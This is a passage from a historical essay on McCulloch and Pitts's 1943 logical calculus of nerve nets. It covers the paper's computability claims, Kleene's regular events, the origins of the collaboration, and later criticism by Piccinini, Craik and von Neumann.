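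McCulloch and Pitts thought that the comparison gave a "psychological justification" for Turing's definition of computability and for two definitions that they called equivalent to it, Alonzo Church's lambda-definability and "Kleene's primitive recursiveness". The first is equivalent, but the second is not. A function is primitive recursive if one can compute it using only repetitions whose number is known before they begin. Addition, multiplication and powers all qualify. But in 1928 the German logician Wilhelm Ackermann had published a function that a machine can compute and that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. McCulloch and Pitts probably meant general recursiveness, which Kleene had also studied and which is equivalent to Turing's definition. Nothing else in the paper depends on the mistake.

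The paper's three references do not include Turing, though the passage mentions both the Turing machine and Turing's definition. Jerome Lettvin, a close friend who had helped to draw the figures, must therefore have misremembered when he said in *Warren and Walter* that neither man knew of Turing's paper in 1943.

### How the claim grew

Later writers often say that the 1943 paper proved its nets equal in power to Turing machines. Piccinini again cites Koch and Segev as an example, who wrote that McCulloch and Pitts had proved their units "capable of universal computation" when enough of them are suitably connected. Piccinini objects that McCulloch and Pitts proved nothing about what their nets could compute in Turing's sense, and that they explicitly said nets without a tape were weaker than Turing machines.

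Koch and Segev also wrote that such a network can perform any computation that a digital computer can. This claim is easier to defend, because a real computer has a fixed amount of memory and is therefore also a finite automaton, which a large enough net could imitate. It would be wrong to treat the computer or the net as having unlimited memory.

Dehghani separates three claims that writers tend to run together. They concern three different devices:

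| Device | Memory | What it can do | Status in the 1943 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A net without loops, plus one neuron that is always active | A fixed number of past steps | Realize every Boolean function of a finite number of inputs | Proved for functions that are false when all inputs are silent, which need no always-active neuron |
| A fixed net with loops | At most 2^N states | Act as a finite automaton | Partly worked out, in a sketch that few could follow |
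| A net with an unlimited tape | Unlimited | Compute whatever a Turing machine can | Stated without proof |

A designer can always add neurons to a net to handle a longer calculation, but each larger net is a different net with its own limit. A single Turing machine can handle inputs of every length.

McCulloch did much to spread the confusion. In September 1948, von Neumann lectured at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behaviour. In the discussion printed with the lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, McCulloch said that he had made no real progress until he saw Turing's paper. He and Pitts had thought they were "treating the brain as a Turing machine", and he was delighted that very simple assumptions were enough to show that "a nervous system can compute any computable number", but he did not mention a tape. The following month, in a letter that Piccinini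 quotes, he wrote that the 1943 paper "shows that such nets can compute any computable number".

The remark at the symposium can be defended, because a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can use the paper as a tape, and Turing had modelled his machine on such a person. The letter is harder to excuse, because it is about nets and describes an unproved remark as a result. Even Piccinini uses the shorthand. His blog post *The Computational Theory of Cognition* says that McCulloch and Pitts argued, "roughly", that neural networks are Turing machines, but adds in parentheses that their nets are technically finite automata, or Turing machines without tapes.

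### Kleene's regular events

In the summer of 1951 Kleene set out to determine exactly what nets with loops can do. He began with the 1943 paper but found its treatment of loops obscure. McCulloch and Pitts had admitted that they presented the argument "very sketchily" for lack of space, and had promised a fuller version.

Kleene also thought he had found a counterexample. In his net, a neuron fires only if the input has fired at every step so far and two other neurons both fired at the start. As he understood one of McCulloch and Pitts's formulas, it should have been enough to know that one suitably chosen neuron fired at the start. He wrote that this "discouraged us from further attempts to decipher Part III", and he started again from the beginning. But McCulloch and Pitts had called that formula "less exact". The exact version just before it refers to the combined state of all the neurons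 they had singled out to describe the loops, so the counterexample may reveal a problem with their notation more than with their result.

He asked which events a net can recognize. He defined an event as any property of the input up to the present, such as "neuron 1 fired two steps ago" or "neuron 1 has never fired". A net recognizes an event if one of its neurons fires, after a fixed delay, exactly when the event has occurred. He called an event definite if it concerns only a fixed number of the most recent steps. Nets without loops can recognize definite events and no others, which is essentially what McCulloch and Pitts had proved.

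Regular events are those that one can build from definite events with three operations:

- Either E or F has just occurred.
- E has just occurred, immediately after F.
- F has occurred, followed immediately by any number of occurrences of E, including none.

The third operation removes the limit on time. For example, "N has fired at some point" is an impulse from N followed by any number of steps of any kind. "N has fired an odd number of times" is also regular, because it is one impulse followed by any number of pairs of impulses, with silent steps allowed anywhere. A finite net can therefore track whether the number of impulses is odd or even for as long as it runs, although it cannot keep an exact count forever.

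Kleene's first main result was that for every regular event there is a net that recognizes it. The proof builds the net in the same order as the event. For "E or F", the nets for E and F share an output neuron. For "E after F", the output of the net for F becomes an extra input that the net for E requires to start. For repetition, the output of the net for E also runs back to its own beginning, forming a loop that lets the net restart. A net may take two steps to recognize even a short event, by which time the next repetition may have started, so Kleene first regrouped the event into pieces at least two steps long.

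The second result is the converse, and it applies to more than nerve nets. Kleene's general notion of a finite automaton was any device made of finitely many parts, each with finitely many states, whose next internal state depends only on its present state and input. He proved that if such a device starts in a known state, the events it can recognize are all regular. The proof takes a route the device can follow from one state to another and cuts it wherever it passes through some chosen state. The pieces between the cuts avoid that state, so they involve one state fewer. Repeating the argument reduces every route to single steps, which the three operations then rejoin.

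Together, the results show that McCulloch–Pitts nets can recognize everything that any finite automaton can. McCulloch and Pitts had shown one case at a time that their simple neurons could replace neurons with changing thresholds or synapses. Kleene's theorems cover all these cases at once, as long as each neuron has a finite number of possible states. Kleene hesitated to adopt McCulloch and Pitts's term "prehensible" because he did not understand their definition, and he asked readers to suggest a more descriptive word than "regular". The name "regular" stayed, and computer scientists now speak of regular languages, which are also studied in the theory of formal grammars.

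### An event that no finite net can recognize

Kleene ended with an event that is easy to describe but not regular, in which the input has fired at every square-numbered step so far (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and at no other step.

Suppose an automaton could recognize this event, and that eight of its states mean "yes, the pattern has held so far". Let the input fire at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 and then stop. The correct answer is still yes from step 26 to step 35, because the next square is 36. The automaton must spend those ten steps in its eight "yes" states, so it repeats at least one of them. Since the input is now constant, the automaton then cycles through "yes" states forever. At step 36 the input fails to fire and the answer should change to no, but the automaton still gives yes. An automaton with more "yes" states fails in the same way at a later square.

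A Turing machine can recognize the pattern by keeping a count on its tape. Kleene noted that the machine is not a finite automaton because, although it uses only a finite amount of tape at any time, nobody can say in advance how much it will need at most.

Kleene pointed out that the event is also primitive recursive, and he proved that all regular events are. Primitive recursiveness covers more than a net without a tape can compute and less than a net with one can, so it fits neither kind of net in the 1943 passage.

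The same example limits a claim von Neumann made in 1948. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* he credited McCulloch and Pitts with proving that a suitable finite net can realize "anything that can be completely and unambiguously put into words", though he questioned how much this helped with very complex behaviour. Kleene's event can be described in one sentence, but no finite net can realize it for an unlimited time. Von Neumann's claim does hold for any fixed period, because a designer can make the net large enough to last that long.

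## How McCulloch and Pitts came to write the paper

McCulloch and Pitts worked on the paper for about two years, and neither was trying to build an intelligent machine. McCulloch dated the paper's central idea, that a nerve impulse amounts to a statement, to the 1920s. He reached this idea through philosophy, psychiatry and experiments on animal brains. Pitts came from a group of mathematical biologists in Chicago who had already published theories of neuron networks.

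### The psychon

McCulloch (1898–1969) came from a family of lawyers, doctors, engineers and theologians, and seemed likely to enter the ministry. In *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It* (1960), he recalled telling a philosophy teacher in 1917 that he had one question to answer: what is a number, such that people can know it, and what are people, such that they can know numbers? He thought Russell had answered the first half by defining numbers as classes. The second half led him to study the brain. After studying philosophy at Yale and psychology at Columbia, he took a medical degree in 1927, solely to learn how the nervous system works.

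He first tried to write a logic of transitive verbs, such as "hit" and "see". In 1923 he gave this up for the logic of propositions and set out to invent a "psychon", the smallest possible mental event. It was to have four properties:

1. It either happens or does not happen.
2. It happens only if its cause has happened, so its occurrence implies that cause.
3. It passes this information on to later psychons.
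4. Psychons combine to form the equivalents of more complicated propositions about their causes.

Suppose that one psychon occurs only after a flash of light and another only after the sound of a bell. If a third psychon needs both of them, its occurrence amounts to the statement "there was a flash and a bell". This infers the causes from their effect. Theorem I of the 1943 paper applies the same reasoning to neurons by expressing the firing of one cell as a formula about earlier inputs.

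McCulloch said it occurred to him in 1929 that psychons might be the all-or-none impulses of neurons. Several neurons converging on another could combine them. He was then a young neurologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, where many patients had tremors after encephalitis. In his *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, he described long discussions with a fellow intern, Samuel Wortis, about whether an impulse was circulating between a patient's spinal cord and muscles, or somewhere in the brain.

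Loops also caused the main difficulty in his theory. He could follow signals from one rank of neurons to the next, but when the path formed a loop, an event seemed to cause itself. Time labels remove this paradox, because a neuron's firing at step 0 and its firing at step 4 are different events. McCulloch began to label his propositions with times during the 1930s, but he listed five remaining obstacles: he had no workable account of inhibition; he was confused about reflexes; he confused two meanings of "implies"; he paid too much attention to electrical fields in the brain instead of keeping to synapses; and he did not know modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders.

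A ring of four neurons shows why remainders matter. If an impulse enters at neuron 1 at step 2, neuron 1 fires again at steps 6, 10 and 14. All these step numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Someone who finds neuron 1 firing at step 14 can work out the remainder but can't tell whether the impulse entered at step 2, 6 or 10.

Almost all the evidence for these early ideas comes from McCulloch's own recollections. Piccinini knows of no records from the 1920s. He points out that McCulloch's later essays place the logic of verbs before 1923, while a biographical sketch from about 1948 places it around 1929. Lettvin wrote that McCulloch had not applied Boolean logic to the brain before he worked with Pitts. Piccinini finds this hard to believe, since Lettvin met McCulloch only around 1940 and may never have learned of the earlier attempts.

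Two documents from 1943 partly support McCulloch's later account. In a letter written around February to the Chicago physiologist Ralph Lillie, he matched the all-or-none behaviour of neurons with "psychic atoms called psychons". The 1943 paper also states that one of its authors had "many years ago" come to regard a neuron's response as equivalent to a proposition. McCulloch therefore did not make up the story in old age, but neither document shows how much of the logic he had worked out before he met Pitts.

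### Philosophers and a biologist at Yale

In the early 1930s McCulloch worked at Rockland State Hospital, where he met Eilhard von Domarus, a German-born psychiatrist who studied the faulty logic of patients with schizophrenia. Von Domarus had used a mixture of German, English, Latin and Greek to write a thesis on the logical structure of the mind. McCulloch spent evenings for more than a year helping him put it into English.

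The thesis was for Filmer Northrop, a philosopher at Yale whom McCulloch had known since 1923. Northrop believed that a science begins by collecting and classifying facts, and matures when it can deduce them from a few principles using logic and mathematics. Physics had made this change with Galileo and Newton. According to Abraham, Northrop thought that biology was beginning to make it in the late 1930s, citing as examples Rashevsky and the British biologist Joseph Woodger, who wanted to set out biology as a system of axioms.

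McCulloch met Woodger when Yale's biologists invited Woodger to work on their problems. According to McCulloch's letter to Lillie, Woodger left because he found their statements too ambiguous to put into logic. At Northrop's seminar, McCulloch also heard Fitch, the logician who later reviewed the 1943 paper, explain the theory of deduction in *Principia Mathematica*. McCulloch urged Fitch to work on the logic of nerve nets.

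In the same letter McCulloch credited Woodger and Fitch with much of his persistence. Before he knew them, he wrote, he had "merely used the nomenclature" of *Principia Mathematica* to keep track of activity in nets. This suggests that his work in 1929 was closer to bookkeeping than to a logical theory.

### The strychnine experiments

From 1934 McCulloch worked at Yale with the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne, and they published more than twenty papers together in six years. Their main tool was strychnine, a poison that causes convulsions. Dusser de Barenne had been using it since the 1910s to find out which parts of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, deal with sensation. He exposed the cortex of an anaesthetized cat and dabbed on a one per cent solution, dyed blue to mark the poisoned spot. After the cat woke, he looked for paralysis and oversensitive skin. The older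 method was to cut out a piece of cortex and see which abilities the animal had lost, but the signs were often vague and the operation could cause further damage.

He and McCulloch added electrical recording. In 1936 they reported that strychnine on a small spot produced large, rapid changes in voltage, called "strychnine spikes", both there and in certain other areas. The effect could be one-way, so that strychnine on area A might produce spikes in area B, while strychnine on B in a separate experiment produced none in A.

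In *Strychnine Neuronography*, Lettvin explains how this reveals the wiring. Strychnine makes the neurons in the poisoned spot fire all at once, at intervals of several seconds. Axons leaving the spot carry these simultaneous impulses to the areas where they end. Unfortunately, axons entering the spot also fire, and send impulses backwards to the cells they came from. If axons run from area A to area B, applying strychnine to either will therefore send impulses to the other.

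When a forward volley reaches the ends of the axons, it produces a large voltage lasting at least thirty milliseconds, whereas a backward volley produces a much smaller one lasting a few milliseconds. The pen recorders of the time could not follow anything faster than about thirty cycles a second, so they drew the forward signal and hardly registered the backward one. Impulses relayed through further neurons arrived scattered over a longer period, which made them easy to tell from a direct volley. A clear spike in B therefore meant that axons ran directly from A to B.

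After Dusser de Barenne died in 1940, McCulloch continued this work in Illinois, mapping connections in macaques and chimpanzees in experiments of three or four days each. Lettvin claims that the method missed some connections but that anatomists never disproved a connection it had revealed. However, Lettvin was McCulloch's friend and defender. In *Warren and Walter* he acknowledges that physiologists had criticized the maps, though he thought most of the criticism baseless.

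Every connection in a McCulloch–Pitts net has a direction. The strychnine maps had accustomed McCulloch to diagrams of directed connections, though the maps showed connections between whole areas of cortex, not between single cells. In the 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts still left open whether each synapse works in only one direction or the anatomy merely makes it look that way, and added that their calculus would work in either case.

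The experiments also could not show that a healthy brain computes with on-off signals, because, according to *The Uses of Strychnine*, the drug itself turns graded responses into all-or-none ones. McCulloch nevertheless recalled that his years at Yale had proved to him that brains "compute thoughts the way computing machines calculate numbers". Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, quotes another version of the remark that mentions "electronic computers". These hardly existed in the 1930s, so he probably made the comparison partly in hindsight.

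### Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

In September 1941 McCulloch moved to the University of Illinois in Chicago as a professor of psychiatry and came into contact with Rashevsky's group at the University of Chicago. Rashevsky had trained as a theoretical physicist in Kiev, emigrated after the Russian Revolution, and worked at the Westinghouse laboratories in Pittsburgh. While studying how microscopic droplets divide, he noticed that living cells divide in a similar way. He taught himself biology, and in 1934 he went to Chicago with money from the Rockefeller Foundation.

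Rashevsky wanted mathematical biology to have the same relation to experiments as mathematical physics. He began with an idealized system that might have no counterpart in nature, worked out how it would behave, and gradually made it more realistic. When critics objected that no real cell was so simple, he replied that physicists get practical results by studying ideal fluids and bodies without size, which do not exist either. Not all biologists accepted this. In a story that Abraham repeats, the physiologist Anton Carlson walked into Rashevsky's office, saw only a desk and a chair, and asked where he kept his apparatus.

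His theory of the nerve fibre assumed that a stimulus produces two substances, one exciting and one inhibiting. In simplified form, their amounts e and i change according to the equations

de/dt = aS − b(e − e₀)

di/dt = cS − d(i − i₀)

where S is the strength of the stimulus, e₀ and i₀ are the resting amounts, and a, b, c and d are constants. Each substance builds up under the stimulus and falls back towards its resting amount when the stimulus stops. The fibre responds when e exceeds i. If the exciting substance changes faster, a steady current will excite the fibre at first and then lose its effect as the inhibitor catches up.

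For networks, Rashevsky used e and i to stand for the exciting and inhibiting effects of one fibre on the next, which together determined how often the next fibre fired. He proposed different arrangements of fibres as mechanisms for conditioned reflexes, for judging which of two things is larger, and for "rational learning and thinking". His 1938 book included these mechanisms, so Lettvin was wrong to call the 1943 paper the first theory to derive a mental process from a nervous mechanism.

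Rashevsky's students soon needed somewhere to publish, so in early 1939 he approached the psychologist Louis Thurstone. By March they had agreed to start the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, at first as a supplement to the journal *Psychometrika*.

### Networks before 1943

One of those students, Alston Householder, looked for general laws that would give the activity of any network from the properties of its fibres and their connections. In papers of 1941 and 1942, he worked out how networks behave under a constant stimulus once their activity has settled. He assumed that each fibre's settled activity is a linear function of its stimulus, and paid particular attention to closed loops.

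Pitts had joined the group by about 1940, and he credited Householder with suggesting the problem of his first papers. In 1942 he simplified the problem by assuming that the time an impulse takes to travel along a fibre, plus the delay at the synapse, was the same for every fibre in a circuit. He used this total as the unit of time, so that activity at one step depended only on activity at the step before. McCulloch and Pitts made much the same assumption in 1943.

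Pitts separated two problems. The static problem is to find the levels at which a network's activity can stay constant. The dynamic problem is to find out whether the activity returns to such a level after a disturbance. In an invented example, a stimulus adds 10 units of activity to a loop at each step, and the loop returns half of its previous activity. At 20 units the activity stays constant, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. From 24 units it goes to 22, 21 and 20.5, so the balance is stable. In an inhibitory loop, the new activity might be 30 minus twice the old. The balance is then at 10 units, but from 11 the activity goes to 8, 14 and 2, moving further from 10 each time.

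In 1943, before his paper with McCulloch appeared, Pitts also posed what he called the inverse network problem, which was to construct, "when possible", a network that produces a given pattern of activity over time. He solved a special case. The same problem, with the same qualification, is one of the two that McCulloch and Pitts set themselves in their joint paper.

Loops, equal time steps and the design of a net to a specification had therefore all appeared in Rashevsky's journal before the 1943 paper, but logic had not. In Pitts's early networks, as in Householder's, fibres carried quantities, and the result of a calculation was a level of activity.

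### Walter Pitts, fact and legend

Pitts (1923–1969) destroyed much of his own work in the late 1950s, and most of what biographers know about his youth comes from friends, especially Lettvin. In the best-known story, bullies chased the twelve-year-old Pitts into a public library, where he discovered *Principia Mathematica*. *Warren and Walter* says he read all three volumes in a week, going home at closing time. In a later interview that Abraham quotes, Lettvin said that Pitts hid in the library overnight, finished the work in three days, and wrote to Russell about problems in the first volume. Russell replied by inviting him to study in England. Lettvin met Pitts about three years after these events and heard about them from him. Neither Abraham nor Piccinini cites a surviving letter.

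Stories also differ about how Pitts met Russell and Carnap. In one, Pitts talks in a Chicago park with Bertrand Russell, whom he knows only as Bert, and Russell recommends a new book by Carnap. Pitts goes to Carnap's office to point out an unclear passage, and Carnap looks at it and sees that it is nonsense. In Piccinini's plainer account, Pitts went to a lecture by Russell at the University of Chicago around 1938 and met Lettvin in the audience. Piccinini warns that some accounts of Pitts's life contain fiction, which McCulloch apparently helped to spread.

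Historians broadly agree that Pitts left home at about fifteen, attended classes in Chicago without enrolling, and studied logic with Carnap and biophysics with Rashevsky. His publications are the firmest evidence of his ability. Before he was twenty, and without a degree, he had extended Householder's theory and simplified its mathematics.

In 1943 Lettvin and Pitts published a "mathematical theory" of certain psychoses in Rashevsky's journal as a joke. Its equations linked the intensity of a patient's emotion to that of the patient's activity. Lettvin later said that nobody noticed it was a satire. Pitts evidently knew how easily Rashevsky's method could produce a theory that looked impressive but had little content.

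### The collaboration

McCulloch presented his ideas about signals in "ranks of neurons" to Rashevsky's seminar in 1941, and recalled meeting Pitts there. Lettvin remembered introducing them at one of the seminars that winter. McCulloch was in his forties and Pitts about eighteen. Pitts was already interested in loops, and McCulloch wanted to use them to explain epilepsy, anxiety, the early stages of memory, and pain that continues after a limb is amputated. Pitts and Lettvin moved in with McCulloch's family for about a year.

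Lettvin lived in the house but admitted that he did not know who had contributed what. McCulloch credited Pitts with the modular arithmetic, the terminology (which Pitts had learned from Carnap) and putting the whole theory into proper form. Aizawa (2012), in *Warren McCulloch's Turn to Cybernetics*, similarly finds that Pitts brought clarity and rigour to McCulloch's views on psychons and loops.

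It is harder to say who thought of using logic. Lettvin believed that Pitts had regarded the brain as a logical machine before he met McCulloch. Piccinini finds no independent evidence of this, and points out that neither Pitts nor anyone else in Rashevsky's group had described networks in logical terms before McCulloch arrived. In a letter of June 1942, McCulloch wrote that outgoing impulses are related to incoming ones as logical consequences are to their antecedents. By then the two men had worked together for about six months, so the idea could have come from Pitts. But the letter and the paper's remark about "many years ago" together make McCulloch the more likely source. Pitts probably contributed the equal time steps, and he did nearly all the mathematics.

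Lettvin also once suggested that McCulloch and Pitts got the idea of neurons as logical devices from David Lloyd, a physiologist who demonstrated direct excitation and inhibition between neurons around 1940. But they do not cite Lloyd, and Lettvin later said that Lloyd's work had nothing to do with their paper. Findings like Lloyd's may still have helped McCulloch with the first obstacle on his list, the lack of a workable account of inhibition.

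The resulting paper differed from the earlier work of Rashevsky's group in several ways:

| | Rashevsky, Householder and Pitts | The 1943 paper |
|---|---|---|
| What a neuron transmits | A quantity, such as a frequency of impulses | One impulse or none at each step |
| Mathematics | Differential equations and linear functions | Propositional logic with time labels |
| How inhibition works | It counteracts excitation by degrees | One inhibitory input stops the neuron from firing |
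| Typical question | At what level does activity settle? | Which earlier inputs make this neuron fire? |
| What a loop does | Settles at a steady level, or fails to | Preserves a trace of a past event |

The change allowed McCulloch to treat a net as drawing conclusions, because "neuron 1 fired at step 3" must be true or false, unlike a frequency of forty impulses a second. McCulloch believed that he and Pitts could publish the paper only because Rashevsky defended the use of logic in biology.

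McCulloch and Pitts did not abandon the older approach. With Herbert Landahl, another of Rashevsky's students, they immediately published a three-page note, *A Statistical Consequence of the Logical Calculus of Nervous Nets*, that proposed a way to define Rashevsky's e and i in terms of the new theory. The connection depends on how often a statement is true. If neuron 1 fires at 10 per cent of steps and neuron 2 at 20 per cent, independently of each other, an AND unit that they excite will fire at 2 per cent of steps (0.1 × 0.2). An AND-NOT unit that neuron 1 excites and neuron 2 inhibits will fire at 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8). A logical formula for single impulses thus yields an equation for frequencies. By 1960 Rashevsky himself considered the logical calculus a better tool than differential equations for describing how neurons interact.

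## The view that the paper was a theory of the brain and mind

McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the mind, on the most literal reading of their 1943 paper. Piccinini credits them with the first use of computation to address the mind–body problem, the question of how thoughts and sensations relate to physical events in the brain. In Kay's view, they made the mind a respectable subject for laboratory science again, after behaviourist psychologists had confined themselves to observable behaviour. Abraham treats the paper as part of McCulloch's search for an "experimental epistemology", a theory of knowledge based on physiology.

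McCulloch's own statements from the time support this view. In May 1943 he told the Illinois Psychiatric Society that medicine had split between psychoanalysts, who talked about ideas and intentions, and other doctors, who talked about matter and energy. Nobody could explain how one patient had both. He thought the gap was closing. Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had just explained purpose through feedback, in which a system corrects its own errors, and McCulloch promised that work on the mind's "formal or logical aspect", by which he meant his paper with Pitts, would come to fruition within a year or two. The paper appeared that December. He also told Lillie that they had deliberately left out faulty neurons. As a psychiatrist he was perhaps more interested in the faults, but he wanted a theory of knowledge and considered faults part of a theory of error.

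The paper appeared in a biology journal and did not mention intelligent machines, both of which fit this reading. The omission is weak evidence, though, because modern computers did not yet exist. Kay thinks that McCulloch and Pitts had noticed the potential for automation, and cites their comparison with Turing machines. But they used the comparison only to justify a definition of computability on psychological grounds. Their closing section, "Consequences", gives a better idea of what they wanted the theory for.

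### The "Consequences" section

McCulloch and Pitts begin the section with cause and effect, repeating that a net's present state often does not determine its earlier states. If a neuron fires whenever at least two of its three inputs are active, we cannot tell from its firing which ones were, and a loop makes it impossible to tell when something happened. They conclude that our knowledge of the world is therefore "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time".

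They thought this ignorance had a benefit, calling it "the counterpart of the abstraction which renders our knowledge useful". For example, a neuron can signal a face seen from either the left or the right because it doesn't distinguish between the two angles.

A change to the net does worse damage to knowledge, because the same activity no longer has the same causes. McCulloch and Pitts gave tinnitus, hallucinations and delusions as examples. They then disputed Immanuel Kant's claim that people can know things only as they appear, never the "thing in itself". They wrote that once the net is determined, the thing in itself "ceases to be unknowable". Piccinini finds this unclear, and suggests they meant that people who knew the structure and past activity of their own nets could work out what had caused the present activity. Even so, the claim fits badly with the rest of the section, where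 McCulloch and Pitts insist that knowing the net is not enough to recover the past from the present.

McCulloch and Pitts made an even bolder claim about psychology, that a full description of the net "would contribute all that could be achieved in that field". They held that the smallest mental event, or psychon, could be no less than the activity of one neuron. Since neurons either fire or do not, they argued, the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. This can mislead, because a group of two-state neurons can represent a belief that comes in degrees. If someone is 70 per cent sure that it will rain, for example, a group of a hundred neurons could represent this by having seventy of them fire.

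McCulloch and Pitts concluded that, in psychiatry, "for prognosis, history is never necessary". If the present state of the net and its future inputs determine what it will do, a doctor who knows them can make a prognosis without asking about the patient's childhood. The conclusion suited McCulloch, who, according to Kay, considered psychoanalysis a delusion.

This view is correct in principle but of little practical use. In the earlier example, the bell makes the dog salivate only if the self-exciting neuron m is already firing. A physiologist who can observe m does not need the dog's history, but anyone else has to ask whether the bell has ever rung with food. McCulloch and Pitts partly conceded this when they wrote that many different nets could produce the same behaviour, so a psychiatrist cannot infer a patient's net from what the patient does.

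McCulloch and Pitts nevertheless declared that "Mind" no longer "goes more ghostly than a ghost". They took the phrase from a 1940 book in which Sherrington had tried and failed to connect mind and body.

### Does a firing neuron mean anything?

These conclusions depend on the claim that a neuron's activity is "inherently propositional", and so is about something, as a statement is. The argument has three steps:

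1. A neuron either fires or does not, so a statement that it fired at a given step is either true or false.
2. Whether a neuron fires depends on earlier firings in the same way that the truth of a compound statement depends on the truth of its parts.
3. The firing is therefore itself a kind of statement and has a meaning.

Piccinini accepts that logic can describe neurons but objects to the third step, the move from formal properties to mental ones, which he expects most readers to find fallacious. For example, two of Shannon's switches in series obey the rule for AND exactly, and an engineer can describe them with true and false statements, but nobody supposes that the switches believe anything. The argument also depends on treating a statement about a neuron as the meaning of its firing. "Neuron 4 fired at step 2" is a statement about the neuron. If the firing has a meaning, it must be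 something else, such as "the skin is cold".

The best reply comes from McCulloch's letters, where he told Lillie that neural activity is related to the outside world as a proposition is to what it proposes. On this view, neural activity gets its meaning from what causes it. A neuron that fires only after cold touches the skin carries information about cold, whether or not anyone describes it in logical notation. Logic then explains how neurons combine simple messages into complicated ones. McCulloch also pointed out that a neuron responds to only some of the energy that reaches the body, so its message is already an abstraction.

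This reply is much stronger than the printed argument, but it has trouble explaining mistakes. In the heat illusion, neuron 3 fires when the heat receptor has fired or when a cold stimulus has just ended. If its firing means whatever reliably causes it, it means "heat, or cold that has just stopped". That is true after a brief touch of cold, so there is no illusion. Calling it an illusion assumes that neuron 3 stands for heat, which McCulloch and Pitts stipulated when they designed the net.

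A defender could add that a neuron's meaning also depends on how the animal uses it. If neuron 3 makes the animal pull away from hot things, then firing after a touch of cold is a mistake, because the animal pulls away for nothing. McCulloch and Pitts had part of this answer, since they also described nets that act purposively by reducing a difference between their inputs and their internal activity, but they did not connect purposive action to what a neuron's firing means. According to Piccinini, McCulloch never explicitly stated the problem of how mental states get their content, and writers on computational theories of mind began to discuss it openly only in the late 1960s.

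### Craik's internal models

In the same year Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, published a different mechanical theory of thought in a short book, *The Nature of Explanation*. He proposed that the brain contains a small-scale model of the world. He divided thinking into three stages. A person translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the results back into action or compares them with what happens. Engineers do the same when they calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it. Craik's favourite comparisons were with machines such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a system of pulleys and wheels that looks nothing like the sea but whose movements match the rise and fall of the tides.

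Craik could explain mistakes more easily. A model makes predictions, and if the tide comes in an hour later than the machine predicted, the machine was wrong. He could also explain why thought is useful, because an animal with a model can try out a dangerous action without performing it. But he did not specify what the parts of the model were or how nerves might build one, whereas McCulloch and Pitts gave exact rules for the parts and how to assemble them. Piccinini does not count Craik's theory as computational in the modern sense, because Craik used the idea of computation only informally.

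The two theories are compatible, since a large enough McCulloch–Pitts net could serve as a Craik model. McCulloch admired Craik, who died in an accident in 1945. According to Kay, McCulloch supported the posthumous publication of Craik's work.

### Why physiologists ignored the theory

Lettvin thought that since neurobiology had no theory, any theory at all should have stirred the imagination of neurobiologists. Instead, he wrote, the whole field "ignored the structure, the message, and the form" of McCulloch and Pitts's theory (quoted in Piccinini). The people it inspired later took up AI.

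Piccinini suggests that physiologists could do nothing with the theory in their laboratories because it made no testable predictions and explained no observations. Even McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their later experiments. Kay adds that physiologists were busy collecting facts and distrusted theories of mind. Lettvin, who stayed in physiology, blamed his colleagues' prejudice against speculation. In *Warren and Walter* he joked that they avoided any mention of mind until they retired.

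Lettvin also thought the paper was bad news for physiologists. Suppose a physiologist has to find out what a processor made of logic gates on several circuit cards is computing. The physiologist can trace the wires, stimulate or remove a card, or record the signals. Lettvin thought these methods would help a repairman find a fault but would never lead to a theory of the machine. In his account, McCulloch drew the same lesson and came to believe that one should first invent a mechanism that could produce a mental process and only then compare it with the brain.

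According to Kay, McCulloch convinced neither psychologists nor psychiatrists of the theory. In the late 1940s he tried to show psychiatrists what it could do by modeling causalgia, a burning pain, as a net in which a reflex circuit keeps re-exciting itself. He proposed that neuroses have a similar repetitive core, but in circuits for appetites.

Lettvin exaggerated a little, because he also recalled a "brief flutter of interest" among physiologists. According to Piccinini, many theorists of the brain went back to differential equations after 1943 but kept the paper's practice of describing what neurons do as computation. The theory's failure in the field it was written for does not count against the view that McCulloch and Pitts meant it as a theory of the brain.

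### Von Neumann's doubt

Von Neumann, who admired the paper, made the most searching criticism of it in a 1948 lecture. He accepted that a finite net could carry out any behaviour that someone had described completely and unambiguously, but he doubted that anyone could describe the more interesting mental abilities that way.

Von Neumann's example was vision. A triangle is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides or are only partly drawn, and each new case makes the definition longer. Recognising triangles is also only a small part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. He suspected that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. It could then be easier to build the net than to describe what it does. McCulloch and Pitts's method begins with a description, so it would not help with abilities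 like this, where it was most needed.

Von Neumann suspected, but did not prove, that there might be no description shorter than a complete list of the brain's connections. That list would still be finite, because a brain has a finite number of cells. *Warren and Walter* therefore overstates his point when it credits him with having shown that most interesting mental processes cannot be defined in a finite number of words.

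McCulloch spoke at the same meeting on "Why the Mind Is in the Head", and one of his remarks suggests how a brain could acquire abilities that nobody has described. In the part of the talk that Kay quotes, he said that people have ten billion neurons but can inherit only the general scheme of their connections, and that chance, in which he included experience, must supply the rest. A rough calculation supports him, since naming just one target for each neuron takes about 330 billion yes-or-no choices and the human genome has room for about six billion. But the nets of 1943 had fixed connections, so this explanation relied on a kind of learning that the theory had left out.

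### Recognising a shape anywhere

McCulloch and Pitts had already tried to explain part of the ability that von Neumann found hard to define. *How we know universals; the perception of auditory and visual forms* (Pitts and McCulloch, 1947) proposed two mechanisms to explain how a brain can recognise a square whatever its size or position, or a chord in any key.

In the first, the brain transforms the image in every relevant way, applies the same test to each version and averages the results. Imagine four light receptors in a ring and a test neuron that fires when receptors 1 and 2 are both lit. The net turns the pattern through all four positions and counts how often the test neuron fires:

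| Pattern | Its four positions (1 = lit) | Test neuron fires | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours lit | 1100, 0110, 0011, 1001 | once | 1/4 |
| Two opposite receptors lit | 1010, 0101, 1010, 0101 | never | 0 |

The average is the same wherever the pattern starts, because a different starting point only changes the order of the four versions. It therefore depends on the shape but not on its position. One test cannot distinguish every shape, so a useful net needs many tests. For a chord, the transformations are shifts up and down the musical scale.

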